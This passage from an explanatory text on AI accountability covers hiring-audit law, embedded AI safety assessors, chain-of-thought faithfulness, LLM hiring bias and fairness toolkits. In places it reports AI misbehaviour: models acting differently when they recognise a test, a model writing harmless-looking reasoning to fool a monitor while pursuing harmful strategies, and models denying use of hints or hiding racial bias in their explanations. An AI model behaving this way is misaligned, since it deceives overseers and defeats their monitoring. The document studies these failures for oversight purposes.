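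The comparison suggests that publicity made a difference, although it involves only five companies, and the three named ones might have improved anyway. Conditions were also favourable, because anyone could buy and test the products, each product had one obvious owner, and customers could switch to a competitor. A rejected job applicant usually cannot test the employer's software and may not know it exists.

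### New York's audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, uses disclosure to address that problem. It covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

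The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ highest selection rate of any category,

where the selection rate is the share of people in a category whom the tool moves forward. Applied to the bank's approvals, the formula gives group B a ratio of 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. This invented example, cut down to four categories, shows why the combinations matter.

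| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 250 | 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White women | 250 | 125 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 250 | 125 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 250 | 75 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selects 45% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.89, and the ratio by race is also 0.89. How badly Black women fare is clear only when the results are broken down by sex and race together.

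Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the sample median. This can miss a gap among higher scorers. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups take a test, and 260 from the first group and 240 from the second score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 75 of them come from the first group, the ratio of interview rates would be 0.33.

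The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 20 people out of 1,000 applicants. The city's guidance doesn't let auditors guess the race or sex of people who declined to state it. Auditors must report how many people this was, so readers can at least see how much of the sample is missing.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a general sign of adverse impact, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with the city's law and may keep using the tool. Any consequence has to come from candidates, journalists or a court. A low published ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, which gives the employer a reason to decide that the law does not cover its software.

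### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview and work experience 30% each, but not if each counts for a third and the score never overrules the other two. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and recruiters may follow the score more closely than the official weighting suggests.

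In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job-seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if all of them did, to 100%, if only the 18 that published an audit did. A missing report may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software falls outside the law's definition, a situation that Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

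The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could ask employers which of these is true, but *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, reported that it had done little to find out. The department relied on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls did not reach the right place. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

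The law sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of use could cost an employer as much as $546,500. However, even fines this large deter few employers if the city rarely looks for violations. Enforcement that relies on complaints also requires people to know that software assessed them, and an employer that illegally fails to notify them makes a complaint less likely. The law was unchanged at the start of 2026, but the department had accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised more active enforcement.

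Ananny and Crawford's argument fits this case well. Publishing every tool's source code would have helped little, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight recruiters give the score. The city could close the gap by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a signed claim of exemption with reasons. Filing neither would then itself be a violation, and a named person would be answerable for a false claim.

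### What different kinds of access can establish

An audit like the one New York requires uses outputs and group labels. Auditors with more access can answer more questions, as with the bank's loan model.

| The auditor has | What she can establish | What she still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions, outcomes and group labels | The model approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B | Why, and whether the bank supplied all its records |
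| The ability to submit invented applications | Whether changing only the postcode changes the decision | How the model treats cases she did not try |
| Explanations of individual decisions | Which inputs deserve investigation, such as credit history | Whether the model is fair |
| The model, its training data and the bank's records | That zeros stand for missing foreign histories, and that the model she tested is the one in use | How loan officers act on the output, unless she also observes them |

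Submitting invented applications is a good way to test for a suspected fault but a poor way to find rare ones. If a fault affects one application in 1,000, an auditor who submits 500 random ones has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing it. An auditor with the training data could search for unusual records and test the model on those.

Post-hoc explanations can make an unfair model look fair, and Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no such method can certify that a model applies the same reasoning to every group. An auditor can use these explanations to choose what to test, then run those tests on the model itself.

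Even full access to a finished model does not show how an organisation built it or how staff use it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued this about the most advanced systems in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo offers the kind of assessment it recommends, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. The point about procedures still applies to the bank, since no test of the loan model would show that officers approve its refusals without reading the files.

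### Proving a property without showing the model

Kroll and colleagues proposed a way for an organisation to keep its model secret and still prove that it applied the model honestly. It works in four steps:

1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is a short string calculated from the model and a random number. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the bank cannot later substitute another model without the mismatch showing.
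2. When the bank decides an application, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed model, given this applicant's data, produces this decision.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitment.
4. If she disputes the decision, a court or regulator can order the bank to open the commitment and can inspect the model in private.

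This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the bank fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. A rule that deducted 50 points from every member of group B would also pass if applied consistently. The bank would have to prove a separate statement about fairness, for instance that the committed model's approval rates on a specified set of applications differ by no more than 5 percentage points between groups. It could not produce a valid proof of that for its own applicants, because the gap among them is currently 20 points.

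*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint, without revealing the tree or the training data. *FairProof* (Yadav and colleagues, 2024) issues a certificate with an individual decision, showing how consistently the model treats people similar to that applicant when their sensitive attributes differ. The paper demonstrates this on small neural networks, and proofs take more time and computation as models grow.

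Other methods protect the applicants' data instead of the model. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus et al., 2018) showed how a company and a regulator can check a model together while neither sees anyone's sensitive attribute. A simplified version needs only addition. Each approved applicant encodes group B as 1 and group A as 0, then splits the number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, with totals wrapping around at 100. The bank receives one share and the regulator receives the other.

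| Applicant | Group | Share sent to the bank | Share sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B (1) | 37 | 64 |
| Second | A (0) | 80 | 20 |
| Third | B (1) | 5 | 96 |
| Total, wrapping at 100 | | 22 | 80 |

The two totals add up to 102, which wraps around to 2, the number of approved applicants from group B. Neither side can learn any one person's group from its own shares. No trusted third party has to hold everyone's ethnicity, but applicants still have to state theirs truthfully.

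All such proofs depend on the data behind them. If the bank chose which applications to include, it could prove that its model was fair on an unusually favourable set. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the test cases after requiring the bank to commit to its model. Cryptography also cannot supply missing facts, such as which refused applicants would have repaid, so the bank cannot prove anything about its true positive rates. A valid proof also does not settle who must answer if it certifies the wrong property.

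### Showing different things to different people

Tiered access is an older compromise and needs no new mathematics. The public might see the bank's rates by group, and an applicant might get a counterfactual explanation of her own refusal. An accredited auditor could see the model's answers to any made-up application she submits. Only a regulator would see the weights and the training data, and it would have to keep them confidential.

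The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives authorities this kind of access to high-risk systems. Article 74 gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests based on the data and documentation have not settled the matter. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

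Under tiered access, the public has to trust whoever holds the top tier. A supervisor that finds the 10-point gap and privately negotiates a correction may help group B, but the refused applicants would never learn that they had grounds for complaint. A useful safeguard is to require the supervisor to publish what it examined, what it concluded and what it ordered the bank to do, even if it keeps the evidence confidential.

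### Assessors inside AI companies

Developers of the most advanced AI models began trying a voluntary form of tiered access in autumn 2026. Outside assessors work inside a company, see material that it will not publish, and report their conclusions to the public. So far they have examined whether models deceive or escape control, not whether they treat groups fairly, but a bank could use the same arrangement to audit its loan model.

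Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

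METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

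OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can have confidential information redacted and can request delays. A delay can be legitimate, since a company may need to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors had already included time to fix findings before publication.

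The detailed terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The nonprofit research lab Transluce set out the terms of its six-week project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). The table also includes Apollo's publication terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

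| Assessment | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm |
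| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with past dealings, that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. A company's sincere claim of secrecy can therefore also hide its weakest point. As a partial remedy, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can question the company's executives using all the evidence, though it belongs to the organisation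 under assessment.

These terms give assessors more freedom than some had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Letting assessors report that evidence is missing makes selective secrecy harder to hide, even if it doesn't recover the evidence.

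### Who controls the assessors

Assessors can also get less access than a company promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its pilot did not provide this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who was not on a pre-approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem confidentially would therefore have good reason not to contact the team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

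In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said that discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Outsiders cannot tell which side describes the agreement correctly, but they know about the dispute because Apollo was free to speak about its access.

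Money can compromise assessors too. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. It also has an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Even an assessor that owns no shares in a company has a reason to be lenient if it depends on the company's goodwill for its next project.

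Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to supervisors inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation at the University of Wyoming, rejected the comparison in a CNBC story summarised by 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入"银行式监管"，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. The proposed assessors can investigate and report, but they cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill said that if the company chooses the assessors, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

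Under Bovens's definition, then, these arrangements provide an actor that explains its conduct to informed questioners. But the actor has mostly volunteered to do so, and the consequences depend on how the public, customers or lawmakers react to the reports. Hill also cautioned that real powers do not guarantee effective oversight, since bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and have been criticized for growing too close to the banks. Supervisors also need a rule to enforce, and the US federal credit rule lost its effects test in July 2026.

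## Bias and explanation in large language models

Most of the methods described so far depend on a fixed list of inputs. A bank's loan model, for example, uses the same few dozen inputs for every applicant, so SHAP can give each input a share of the score, and an auditor can change the postcode and leave everything else alone. A large language model, which produces text in response to a written prompt, has no such list.

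Suppose the bank's personnel department asks a language model whether to interview a job candidate. The input is the whole prompt, which contains the CV, the instructions and any text about the bank. The candidate's name, a mention of a women's football club or a turn of phrase might reveal her sex, and the bank cannot remove that information by deleting a single column. The same model may also answer customers' questions and summarise contracts, so a fairness test on hiring covers only a small part of what it does.

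Unlike the loan model, a language model can also produce a fluent explanation of its answer. Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often assume that this text shows how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 did.

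### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

A faithful explanation identifies what actually influenced the model's answer. Barez and colleagues require that the stated steps affect the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on those steps, and that the account include every important cause, though not every calculation inside the network. They also want the reasoning to be sound, which fits this definition less well because an accurate account of bad reasoning is still accurate, as they partly concede.

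Changing one detail in a prompt can test both whether a language model is biased and whether its explanation is accurate. Say a bank asks a model whether to interview Emily, and the model recommends her, citing her five years of Java programming. The bank then changes "Emily" to "Greg" and leaves the rest of the CV alone. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the bank runs each version 100 times. If Emily gets 90 recommendations and Greg gets 70, the name influenced the result, and an explanation that mentions only Java is incomplete. The bank can also test the stated reason by deleting the five years of Java from Emily's CV. If the model still recommends her 90 times, her Java experience had little influence on the recommendation.

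Turpin and colleagues ran an early and influential test of this kind in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the test reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

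Newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, did better but still left a lot out. When Chen and colleagues (2025) included a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans, using their own set of hints, got 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. The 20-point difference between the two R1 results suggests that these rates depend heavily on the hints researchers choose. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint in the question while demonstrably using it.

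Models can also leave out parts of their reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. The model described only adding the digits and carrying the one when asked how it got the answer.

Hint tests can make a model look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to check option C first, and the check it writes out might then actually determine the answer. The explanation would omit why the model started with C, but the steps it reported would be real. This defence is weaker when the unmentioned detail is a candidate's race, because she would need to know that it influenced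 the decision.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Another problem with hint tests is that newer models are influenced by the hints less often, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. When a model ignores a hint, researchers have nothing to check its explanation against. The paper proposes testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

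They took real records from seven data sets, including heart disease, incomes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about car crashes. A model answered a question about one record and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer for a second record that differed in at most two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

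gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The results held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

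To test whether any plausible explanation would help the predictors, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could supply from the question and answer alone. Those reasons may well be correct, but they are weak evidence that a model is describing its own workings.

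Between 5% and 15% of explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, again killing the men.

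The positive and negative findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose the bank's model compares 1,000 pairs of similar candidates, and predictors guess its second answer correctly 700 times. Explanations that cite experience and qualifications raise this to 800, eliminating 33% of the errors, which is close to the best result in the study. The candidate's name could still have decided 50 of the remaining 200 cases without any explanation mentioning it. The explanations would be useful on average but would omit the name's influence in the cases where a rejected candidate has grounds for complaint.

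Gains also varied with the kind of question, averaging 43% on the diabetes data and only 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the income data, changing a person's race or sex did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures they saw came from difficulty in putting complicated criteria into words, not from hiding social bias. This conclusion may not carry over to hiring, where race is an unacceptable reason for a decision.

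### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on hiring decisions. They took about 110 real CVs from information technology and varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Each model decided whether to invite the candidate for an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, and the researchers averaged the results over all four. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same CVs.

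The warnings seemed to work with a bare prompt, and the differences were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With text about Meta, the difference between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights. It reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

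Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. An employer that checked its model with one prompt could therefore introduce a bias by later adding a sentence to it.

Every bias that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that passages on diversity from Meta's careers page were the cause, but removing them left the bias about the same size. An employer can't dismiss this bias as harmless, because discrimination law generally protects people of every race and both sexes. An audit might also miss it. If a model invited 61% of Black candidates and 50% of white ones, the impact ratio under New York's hiring law would be 0.82, just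 above the traditional warning level of 0.8.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. The researchers anonymised the CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models with downloadable weights then favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse.

The models' stated reasoning did not reveal this bias. In settings where the bias was statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. They found none that mentioned race or sex. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but the reasoning never mentioned either. A personnel manager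 reading these files one at a time would have found ordinary comments about skills and experience.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that a chain of thought may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the written steps to reach an answer. Screening a CV doesn't require a long calculation, and a model can easily write a plausible justification for either decision.

### Removing race and sex from the model's internal representation

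Since warnings in the prompt were unreliable, the researchers changed the models themselves. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space, so that moving the activations along the direction makes the concept stronger or weaker. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers ran the model on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differed in the race or sex of the person described. They averaged the activations for each group.
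2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and adjusted for how much each number normally varies. This gave a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. They calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processed a CV, they moved its activations, v, to the midpoint along that direction, at every layer and for every piece of text:

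v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the position of the activations along u. Suppose the group averages are 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. One version of a CV sits at 2.5 and the other at 5.5. The edit moves both to 4, and later layers can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The rest of the representation, such as what the model has read about Java, stays as it was except where it overlaps with u.

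The researchers could do this only with the four models whose weights they could download. In those models, the bias fell below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all settings, including the tests with college names. To check for damage, they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
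| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The smallest model lost 3.7 points, which an employer might notice. A cruder edit, which removed the direction completely instead of moving the activations to the midpoint, stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers. The midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. Neither check shows whether the edited models still pick the best candidates, because the study had no data on job performance.

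This approach avoids part of the conflict between fairness and privacy. The directions came from invented people, so an employer could apply the edit without knowing any real candidate's ethnicity. The employer would still need that information to compare interview rates between ethnic groups, and the edit does not guarantee equal rates. The edit makes the model treat two versions of one CV alike, but the groups' CVs may differ in experience or education.

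### What internal evidence can and cannot diagnose

A direction that separates Black from white names in a set of examples may represent race, or it may represent something else that went along with race in those examples. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a neuron becomes active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is assigning sex by profession, which is a bias. If it detects men, the model is doing what Spanish grammar requires. Both explanations fit the training data, so an investigator has to test the model on sentences about female doctors and male nurses.

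Karvonen and Marks found their directions in invented scenarios, but the edit also reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse on real CVs that contained no names. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and that the directions captured something more general than a list of names. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, and that they could not isolate race as the only cause.

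Lee and colleagues list further weaknesses of current methods. Changing an internal feature often alters other behaviour, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. Several different features can also appear to control the same behaviour. In one case, a feature that researchers had linked to refusing requests in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. The hiring edit carried over better, but only across the settings that Karvonen and Marks tried, which did not include full job descriptions.

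Like TCAV, the edit works only on characteristics chosen in advance. The study covered only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (male and female candidates), so the edited models could still disadvantage people for their age or a disability. Measuring the bias again after an edit can test a suspected cause, but it can't show whether an employer may lawfully give weight to a particular college.

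### Why developers show summaries of reasoning

Some developers do not let the public see a model's full chain of thought. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its own option to monitor the raw reasoning. Anthropic said in its documentation for the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, that summaries help prevent misuse.

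The competitive reason resembles a lender's reason for keeping its scorecard secret, since a rival could train its own model on the published reasoning. The monitoring reason is that OpenAI wanted to keep the raw reasoning free of training that would make it more acceptable to readers, and did not want to show users unpolished text. An experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe, supports the worry about such training. A model rewarded partly for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Keeping the raw reasoning private could therefore make it more informative, though only to the company.

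Outside researchers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning can't always tell why an explanation is incomplete. Suppose a researcher swaps the names on a CV, the decision changes, and the summary doesn't mention race. The model may have left race out of its written reasoning, or it may have written about race and the summary omitted it. The researcher can show that the decision is biased but can't tell which of these happened, and a developer would need to fix them differently. She can still test whether summaries help people predict the model's behaviour. If the company gave embedded assessors the raw text, somebody outside the company could compare it with the summary.

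### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Visible reasoning is one of 100 items in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Each item is a yes-or-no question about what a company discloses. Thirty-four items cover the resources that went into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it.

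The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched for public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

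IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best, perhaps because businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks and so ask more questions.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. But the drop in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new in 2025 and only 9 were unchanged, and the team had made several questions stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the Index, and all four scored below average. Without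 them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A high score shows that a company answers questions, but a company with a biased model could still earn one. For a bank choosing a model to screen CVs, a few of the individual items matter more than the total. Only four of the 13 companies had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM had also published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests. Wan and colleagues count bias among the risks that companies should evaluate, but even a published result may come from a prompt as bare as the one that made the hiring models look fair. The bank would therefore have to swap the names on the CVs itself, using the prompt it intends to run.

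## Toolkits that combine error analysis, explanation and fairness checks

The bank's loan model takes a fixed list of inputs, so its developers can check it with ready-made software. Free packages calculate group fairness measures, attributions and counterfactual explanations, but most do only one of these. A developer who finds a gap between groups with one package has to move the data and the model to another to look for the cause. Microsoft gives this as a reason for its Responsible AI dashboard, which combines several packages in one interface. The company introduced it in December 2021 and made it generally available on Azure, its cloud service, in November 2022 (Minsoo, *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, 2022).

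### What goes into the dashboard and what comes out

Microsoft divides debugging into three stages. The developer identifies where the model goes wrong and for whom, diagnoses the causes, and then tries to mitigate them, for instance by retraining the model on better data. The dashboard covers the first two stages. The developer gives it the model, the training data and a set of test cases with known outcomes, then chooses which components to run.

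| Component and source package | Use | What the developer specifies | What she gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error analysis (Error Analysis) | Identify | The features to search | Subgroups in which the model makes unusually many or few errors |
| Fairness assessment (Fairlearn) | Identify | The groups and measures to compare | Each measure by group, and the largest difference or ratio between any two groups |
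| Interpretability (InterpretML) | Diagnose | The cases to explain | The inputs that matter most overall, in a cohort or for one person |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | Diagnose | The output she wants and the inputs that may change | Altered versions of each case that get that output, ten by default |
| Causal analysis (EconML) | Support decisions | The factors that somebody could change | The estimated effect of each factor on real outcomes, with confidence intervals |

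DiCE's counterfactuals show which changes to an applicant's data would change the model's decision, while EconML estimates how such changes affect real outcomes. DiCE might find that the model would approve an applicant who closed a credit card, and EconML might estimate from past loans that closing a card has no effect on repayment. The bank could conclude from these results that applicants could game the input. But the causal estimate may be wrong if the data omit a relevant factor. If careful people are more likely both to close cards and to repay, and no column measures carefulness, the estimate may show an effect that does not exist.

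### Finding a cohort with an error tree

The error analysis component marks each test case as right or wrong. It then trains a small decision tree, called an error tree, to separate the model's mistakes from its correct decisions using the applicants' features. Each branch defines a cohort, meaning a subgroup of cases that share certain features. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* defines two figures for each branch:

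error rate = errors in the branch ÷ people in the branch

error coverage = errors in the branch ÷ all the model's errors.

Suppose the error tree for the loan model isolates 100 people who became self-employed within the past year, 50 from each group.

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Errors in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently self-employed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
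| Everyone else | 108 of 750 (14.4%) | 24 of 150 (16%) | 132 of 900 (14.7%) |
| All applicants | 128 of 800 (16%) | 48 of 200 (24%) | 176 of 1,000 (17.6%) |

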